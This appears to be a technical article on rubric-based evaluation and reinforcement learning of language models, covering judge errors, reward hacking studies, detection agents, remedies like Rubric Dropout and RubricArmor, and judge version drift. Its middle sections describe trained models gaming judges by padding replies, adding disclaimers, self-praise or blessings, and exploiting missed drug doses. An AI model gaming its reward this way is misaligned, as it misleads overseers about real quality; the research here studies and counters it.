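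Both methods move a score towards the human labels, whether or not those labels are right. If a perfect judge gives the first chatbot 0.60 but people mislabel 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, they will pass 58% of its replies. Prediction-powered inference would then lower the accurate score of 0.60 to 0.58. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that the evaluator has a rule for settling disagreements. But for an indeterminate item such as "uses plain language", a strict panel and a lenient one would produce different pass rates even if both followed that rule, and both methods would correct scores towards whichever panel's labels were used.

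## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Statistical corrections can repair a chatbot's average score, but they don't identify which verdicts were wrong. This matters more when developers train a model on the scores, because each reply's score then affects how the model changes.

### From a score to a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, receives a number called a *reward* for each, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. When developers train on a rubric, the reward is the rubric score. The experiments below all use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats five steps:

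1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, often 16.
2. A judge gives a verdict on every rubric item for every reply.
3. The metric turns the verdicts into one reward per reply.
4. The software compares each reward with the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
5. The software adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

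Training usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed.

Suppose the model writes four replies about chest pain. The first two are Responses 1 and 2 from the original example, the third meets items A and C, and the fourth meets only C. The last column shows the advantages if the judge overlooks the careless drug dose in Response 1.

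| Reply | Items met | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Advantage if the judge misses the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | A, C, D | 0.28 | −0.60 | +0.90 |
| Response 2 | B, C | 0.44 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Third reply | A, C | 0.72 | +1.53 | +0.90 |
| Fourth reply | C | 0.17 | −1.13 | −1.51 |

One wrong verdict causes training to encourage the careless dose as strongly as the best reply. It also causes training to discourage Response 2, even though the judge got every verdict on that reply right. An error that raises every reward in the group equally does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes it.

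The damaging errors are those that depend on what a reply contains. If the judge tends to overlook confidently stated drug doses, training makes replies with such doses more common, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake. A judge that was right 95% of the time on the original model's replies may be much less accurate a few hundred training steps later. This can happen without the model detecting the judge's mistakes, as long as it occasionally writes a reply that benefits from one. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. Shan and Shao compare it to overfitting, with the model fitting one imperfect rubric too closely.

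### Separating two gaps

A reward can rise without real improvement for two reasons. The judge may pass items that the reply doesn't meet, as with the missed drug dose. Or every verdict may be right but the rubric omits something important, as with the reply that scored 18 out of 18 while telling the user that the pain was probably indigestion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two gaps separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics from RubricHub, using about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the judge for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On the untrained model's replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with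 the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

The researchers measured the scorer's errors by comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's, using the same replies, rubric and metric. To find out what the rubric missed, they had the panel's three models compare the trained model's replies with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

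### When the judge accepts too much

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

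The rise under GPT-4o-mini also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts, so it isn't limited to small models.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. However, the second row is weak evidence that any hacking remained. GPT-OSS-120B matched experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did (a macro F1 of 80, compared with 79 to 81), so the panel may have been wrong about some of the disputed items. Random errors are also more common among verdicts that have just changed. A flat rate of 15% to 28% could therefore be mostly ordinary error, but the rise under GPT-4o-mini is much harder to explain that way.

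The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted items by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an item when the reply met only some of its requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the precise one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions hardly differed between the judges or changed during training. Training seems to have produced more of the replies that judges already misread, rather than new kinds of error.

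The harm on an outside test was modest. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text) but still scored well above the original model. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after step 200, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

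Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They collect the model's replies with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the model is to write those replies with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the probabilities were closest would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score was highest.

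### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel's preference reversed when it judged without the rubric. It preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The paper's table of majority votes, which excludes ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%. The panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

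| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items, and items of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. RubricHub's designers had removed penalties because judges applied them badly, which probably contributed to the imbalance. In HealthBench, which has penalties, the figures are 76.1% and 22.5%.

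Adding material to a reply usually raises its score under these rubrics. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The biggest improvement was on rubric items for safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical reply. The share of these items met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The evidence on whether the replies became worse comes from the rubric-free judges, whose standard favors shorter replies. They rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall rating, so their prompt is in effect a short general rubric. Conciseness, and to some extent relevance, count against long replies. Factual correctness is scored by the number of mistakes, with 5 out of 7 for one or two false claims and 1 for five or more. A reply that is three times as long therefore gets a lower mark even if the same share of its claims is false. The judges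 are also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply.

Replies that met more of the presence items tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). The fall in factual correctness may therefore partly be a second penalty for length.

No physicians compared the two models' replies, and the study's expert labels test only whether judges apply single items correctly. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02 and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of majority votes. The experiment is good evidence that training made the replies longer and less focused in ways the rubric didn't penalize, but weaker evidence that they became worse overall, because that depends on how much a reader values brevity.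 A blind comparison by physicians or patients would be a better test.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

In reward hacking, training increases the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, the researchers added a known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

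reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the reply has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers used four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the reply itself and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good replies. On HealthBench, blessings were about as common in successful early replies as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful replies, and hacking began at step 460. Hacking did not appear in the run with blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the run with the special format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were so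 rare in these two runs that the model had little chance to discover the bonus.

The harm depended on which feature the planted bias rewarded. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 when the bias rewarded certain words, 43.2 when it rewarded blessings and 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise. Only the self-praise bias left the model worse than before training, but the other two eliminated most of the gain.

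A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. Real judges probably have several smaller biases at once. The ordinary judge is also a language model with its own biases, so its score is only a proxy for true quality.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that uses training logs to find when the hacking began. The agent has access to the prompts, replies, rubrics and combined rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down the step where it became much more frequent. The table shows each detector's distance from the reference starting points, summed over the six runs.

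| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Their agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with a Qwen model | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Monitor that reads one step at a time | 217 on the runs it detected | 3 |

The monitor's failures are understandable, because a reply that ends with a blessing looks harmless to anyone who hasn't noticed that nearly all recent replies end that way. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Once hacking is detected, the developer still has to decide what to change.

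### Changing the scorer

The simplest remedy is a more accurate judge. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted fewer rubric items than GPT-4o-mini. With it as the judge, the overall rubric-free rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a better judge can't penalize a fault that no rubric item covers, and GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run.

A cheaper option is to train with a weak judge and use a strong one only for occasional checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, as the separate judge. They tested the model on HealthBench Hard every 20 steps. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions,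 the score from Sonnet fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. A developer who ran these checks could keep the version of the model that Sonnet scored highest.

### Changing which items count

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, Rubric Dropout, changes the metric by ignoring a random share of the rubric's items at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same items, so that no reply wins because it had easier ones. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

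Randomly ignoring some items during training is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one item from earning a reward every time. Suppose one reply beats its group's average by 10 points on a single item, while another beats it by 2 points on each of five items. If each item has a 50% chance of being ignored, both replies have an average lead of 5 points. But the first reply's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's is between 2 and 8 about 94% of the time. Broad improvements therefore get a steadier signal than narrow ones. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an unproven intuition.

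The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600, by the share of items ignored.

| Model | Medical: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues recommend ignoring 30% to 50% of the items. They tested five rates on the medical prompts with the largest model. The score rose by 0.6 points at 20%, 1.0 at 30%, 0.4 at 40% and 2.0 at 50%. It fell by 0.5 at 60%, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes a good reply.

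These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but the 4B medical model was trained twice at 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, but the science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

Dropout also mainly slows the decline after the peak. The best scores during training were similar with and without it. In medicine they were 31.5% with dropout (ignoring half the items) and 31.2% without, and in science they were 69.8% and 67.5%. Keeping the best version from ordinary training would have been better than continuing to step 600 with dropout, so the method is most useful to developers who don't have a separate judge to find the peak.

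Dropout works less well when a rubric has duplicate items. If the chest-pain rubric also has the item about calling an ambulance, ignoring half the items at random removes both versions of the emergency advice only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons Yang and colleagues report. The largest gain was for the 4B medical model, but in an earlier pair of runs with that model, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

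Neither version can make up for a missing item. The separate judge in these tests also used a rubric, so the results provide little evidence about faults that rubrics omit. Random dropout also sometimes removes an essential item, such as the one about emergency care. Yang and colleagues mention exempting such items but didn't test the idea.

### Repairing the rubric

Developers have to change the rubric to close the gap that a better judge leaves open. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that tries to do this before training starts. One language model writes a reply meant to pass every item despite a serious defect. If the reply gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad reply now fails an item and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items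 have been kept. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no change.

This automates half of the test Sadler suggested for marking criteria, the search for poor work that does well on every criterion. In the paper's simplest example, a rubric checks only that a reply names Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is repaired. With the chest-pain rubric, an attacker might well find the reply that blames indigestion.

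In pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 74.0% for the best other method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Writing the bad replies seems to matter, since accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. On one of the benchmarks, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 items to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better items.

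They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user questions and compared RubricArmor with four other ways of generating the rubrics. Its rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although some margins were below one point. The two exceptions were win rates that didn't adjust for length or style. RubricArmor led in every comparison that did, which suggests that its models weren't winning simply by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

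The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. RubricArmor relies on a language model to recognise defects, so the rubric may omit any fault that the model misses. It also needs many model calls for each prompt, and it can block only the shortcuts that the attacker finds before training begins. A more direct test would be to train one model on repaired rubrics and another on the originals, then have people who haven't seen either set of rubrics compare the models' replies.

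## How to tell a change in the model from a change in the evaluation

Developers usually judge a round of training by comparing the new model's score with the old one's, which is fair only if the rubric, metric and scorer were the same both times. Suppose one chatbot wrote both chest-pain replies from the original example, so its score is the average of their scores, 0.36. The table shows how that average changes when the evaluation changes but the replies stay the same.

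| Change | Response 1 | Response 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Rubric: item A now requires emergency advice in the first sentence, and Response 1 gives it in the last | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Metric: item D costs 4 points instead of 8 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Scorer: a new judge misses the careless drug dose | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Missing results: software can't read the judge's output for Response 1 and leaves it out | none | 0.44 | 0.44 |

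Someone who saw only the averages could conclude that the chatbot had become much better or much worse.

### Freezing or revising

The simplest protection is to keep the evaluation the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network set up by nine countries and the European Union, recommends this for scoring. Evaluators may adapt prompts to each model, but they should always compare outputs using the same criteria, rubrics and graders.

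The argument against freezing an evaluation is that it can become wrong. If a rubric item gives the blood pressure at which treatment should start and medical guidance changes, models that give current advice lose points under the frozen rubric. Freezing SWE-bench Verified would have kept its faulty tests, and freezing a judge keeps its errors after better judges appear.

NAAIMES also allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, but asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. They should also use one part of the test items to adjust the evaluation and another to report results. This works for a single comparison, but not for a benchmark that runs for years, because people find faults after the first scores are public and graders' criteria keep drifting.

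There is no settled standard. The network's guide builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, announced in January 2026, with comments invited until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Evaluators can revise a benchmark and still relate its new scores to earlier ones if they score some of the same outputs with both versions.

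### Re-scoring stored outputs

Suppose an old model scored 62 with the old scorer and a new model scored 70 with a new one. The evaluators kept the old model's outputs, so they run the new scorer on them and get 67. The 8-point rise then divides into two parts:

70 − 62 = (70 − 67) + (67 − 62) = 3 + 5

The new scorer accounts for 5 points of the change in score, and the new model for only 3. This split is valid only if both models answered the same questions and the rubric and metric stayed the same.

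This division assumes that the new scorer gives both models 5 points more than the old scorer would, but the evaluators have measured that difference only on the old model's outputs. To check the assumption, they need a fourth figure, the old scorer's result for the new model.

| Old scorer's result for the new model | New model's lead, old scorer | New model's lead, new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 | 3 |
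| 69 | 7 | 3 |
| 60 | −2 | 3 |

In the first row, the assumption holds. In the second, the new model improved by 7 points or by 3, depending on the scorer, and in the third it improved according to one scorer but not the other. Evaluators would need human labels to determine which scorer is right. If the old judge still runs, it would be careless not to get the fourth figure. If its provider has withdrawn it, nobody can test the assumption, which is a good reason to choose a judge whose weights evaluators can download and keep.

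Exam boards have the same problem whenever they write a new exam, because a higher average could mean better candidates or easier questions. They solve it with *test equating*. In one common design, the two exams share some *anchor* questions. If last year's candidates averaged 62, this year's averaged 70 and both groups did equally well on the anchors, the new exam was probably 8 points easier. If this year's group also did better on the anchors, part of the rise is due to stronger candidates.

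Stored outputs work like the anchor questions in exam equating, except that they hold the answers fixed while the marker changes. Exam boards can do this too, by mixing last year's essays into this year's marking. Equating similarly assumes that the anchor questions are equally hard for both groups, and it fails if the questions leak.

The adjustment doesn't have to be a constant. *Linear equating* also allows for a change in how widely scores spread:

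converted score = new mean + (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (old score − old mean)

If the old scorer's results have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new scorer's results on the same outputs have a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 20, an old score of 52 corresponds to a new score of 47, and an old score of 72 to a new score of 87. The new scorer gives higher scores on average but lower scores to weak outputs.

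### What happens when evaluators replace a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how judges change between versions. They had the old and new versions of three judges rate 348 machine-learning research proposals, which were based on conference submissions that human reviewers had assessed. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors. The table gives results for the other 300 (a sample of 220 for Qwen and Gemma), with shifts in standard deviations. The third column shows how much of the top 30% changed between versions, and the last shows how far that exceeds the change from running a single version twice.

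| Judge | Average shift | Change in the top 30% | Excess over a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The last column matters because the selections were already unstable. For Qwen and Mistral, most of the turnover would have happened without a new version.

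Gemma's scores shifted little on average, but the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. If a scorer changed in this way between the evaluations of a weak old model and a strong new one, the new scorer might give the old model's outputs 57 instead of 62, and the new model's outputs 70 instead of 66. Evaluators who had only the new scores would credit the new model with a 13-point improvement, although the improvement would be 4 points with the old scorer. The larger gap could still be closer to the truth, because the new Gemma was much better at separating sound anchor proposals from flawed ones.

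Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its explanations still differed between proposals, and when it listed defects instead of giving a score, the lists separated sound anchors from flawed ones. Somebody who read a few explanations would probably have missed the fault, but a count of the scores would have revealed it. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the fault didn't appear when the judge reviewed code.

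Zhang and Yang also tried a linear conversion between old and new scores, which they fitted on 24 anchor proposals. It was supposed to explain at least two thirds of the average gap on the other proposals, but it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. With a larger random sample, the conversion could recover Qwen's average. But even a conversion fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Converting old scores may therefore be good enough to report an average, but it can't show which outputs the new judge would rank highest.

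They recommend testing a new judge on anchors, with about 200 calls, before using it:

1. If most scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates good work from bad, don't use it.
2. If the ranking changes more than it does between repeat runs, re-score everything or keep the old judge.
3. If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

On the full pool, the rankings from all three judges changed by more than they did between repeat runs, even though Zhang and Yang treat Qwen's change mainly as one of level. They also settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data. When they applied these thresholds to a later change, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors correctly showed a stricter judge but gave a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on the larger pool. A small anchor set seems better at detecting a problem than at measuring it. All these judges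 rated whole proposals on a scale. Other experiments found such ratings more sensitive to wording than yes/no verdicts, so verdicts on rubric items might change less.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and no difference was statistically significant. But equally accurate judges can still give different verdicts. If two judges each get 15 of 100 comparisons wrong, they can disagree on as many as 30.

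### Watching for changes nobody announced

Companies that monitor a chatbot every day may not know that their judge has changed, because the provider can update the model without renaming it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a permanent check. The company sets aside some outputs with human labels and has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these old outputs, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

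In tests where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It did so in 110 of 120 runs when a stricter prompt also set off the alarm for the chatbot. Li compares the method with repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, which Li describes as common industry practice. Repeated testing raised false alarms in 75% of simulations where nothing changed, because each test adds another chance of one. Li's test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

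The method can miss a change in the chatbot when the judge changes at about the same time. If both alarms go off within a set period, it attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the chatbot's alarm unreliable. The company then has to re-score recent outputs to find out whether the chatbot also got worse. The company also needs to add newer outputs to the anchors occasionally, because a judge may score old and new styles of writing differently.

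### Recording which scorer gave the verdict

PyRIT, Microsoft's testing tool, identifies each scorer by an *identity hash*, a short code that it computes from the scorer's full configuration. The configuration includes the scorer's type, prompts, model name, temperature (which controls randomness) and any other settings. Changing any of these changes the hash. PyRIT stores a scorer's accuracy against human labels under its hash, so an evaluator who edits the scorer's prompt can't mistakenly attribute the old prompt's accuracy to the new one.

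A new hash doesn't necessarily mean that the scorer behaves differently. In Microsoft's published results, raising one scorer's temperature to 0.9 changed its hash, but its accuracy only fell from 79.2% to 77.7%, well within the margin of error. A silent update to the scorer's model is more dangerous. The hash contains the model's name but not its weights, so it stays the same even though the stored accuracy may no longer apply, a problem that Li's anchors could detect.

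The human labels and definitions need versions too. When either changes, PyRIT measures the scorer again and replaces the old result, on the assumption that the newer version is authoritative. Anyone who wants to compare accuracy across versions has to keep the earlier figures somewhere else.

For whole evaluations, NAAIMES suggests three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes with a major redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. These categories describe how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to its effect on scores. Lowering item D's weight from 8 points to 4 looks like an adjustment, but it reverses the ranking of the two chest-pain replies. Separate version numbers for the rubric, metric and scorer would be more useful because they would show whether old scores can be recalculated from existing verdicts or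 the outputs must be judged again. Evaluators also need the stored outputs and the judge's logs, and NAAIMES advises keeping both.

Some evidence suggests that a judge can stay stable when evaluators don't change it. More than a year after OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against physicians on HealthBench, *Does the Citation Matter?* reported a repeat of the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples. The macro F1 was 0.707, almost identical to the original 0.709. The margin of error for a sample of this size is roughly 0.02, so the check could have missed a small change, and individual verdicts could have changed in ways that cancelled out. It also covered only the kinds of item that physicians had graded. But it would probably have detected a shift as large as those Zhang and Yang found between versions. The result supports keeping GPT-4.1 for comparisons with earlier HealthBench scores.

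### Counting failed gradings

The average score can change even with the same scorer if the software treats failures differently. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains how Inspect handles output it can't read. If the judge's output contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves the sample out of the average, because the judge is part of the measuring instrument. If the model under test answers in the wrong format, Inspect's built-in answer extractors mark the answer incorrect, because following the requested format is part of the task.

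Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the scorer marks 60 answers correct and 30 incorrect. The reported accuracy depends on how the other 10 are counted.

| The other 10 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's output is unreadable | 60/90 = 67% |
| A new judge gives readable grades and passes 3 | 63/100 = 63% |
| The model's own answers have the wrong form | 60/100 = 60% |

In this example, switching to a judge that follows instructions better lowers the score by almost 4 points, even if the two judges would agree on every answer. The score drops because the answers missing from the first judge's results were worse than the rest, which is plausible if the judge is more likely to fail on long or confused answers.

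The way an evaluation handles crashes can also change a model's score. In one of UK AISI's examples, a model has one correct answer, one incorrect answer and one task that an error interrupted. Its accuracy is 1/2 if Inspect leaves out the interrupted task, but 1/3 if the evaluator turns on an option to score unfinished work and the scorer marks that work incorrect.

Inspect reports how many samples it scored and how many it couldn't, so readers can often spot a change in coverage. But repeated attempts can hide such a change. If a model answers a question twice, and the judge marks one answer correct and returns an unreadable grade for the other, Inspect by default gives the question a score of 1 and counts it as fully scored.

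Inspect can also misread verdicts when it converts them to numbers. According to Inspect's guide to custom scorers, the default converter gives 1 for "C" (correct), 0.5 for "P" (partial), and 0 for "I" (incorrect) or "N" (no answer). It also recognises numbers and words such as "yes" and "true", but an unfamiliar word such as "pass" becomes 0. If a custom scorer returns "pass" for 70 of 100 answers and "fail" for the rest, the reported accuracy is 0% instead of 70%. Most people would notice that, but they might not notice if a scorer that gave 40 answers "C", 30 "P" and 30 "I" began writing "partial" instead of "P", which would lower the average from 0.55 to 0.40. Inspect converts verdicts before it calculates the metric, so an evaluator who uses other words has to supply the right values at the conversion step.

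If an evaluation doesn't record when its software fails to read a verdict, nobody can correct for those failures later. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and the final verdicts were up to 31.7 percentage points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it kept neither the raw replies nor a count of the failures. Some of the gain may have come from readable verdicts replacing those default votes, so the researchers don't claim that debate made the judges more accurate.
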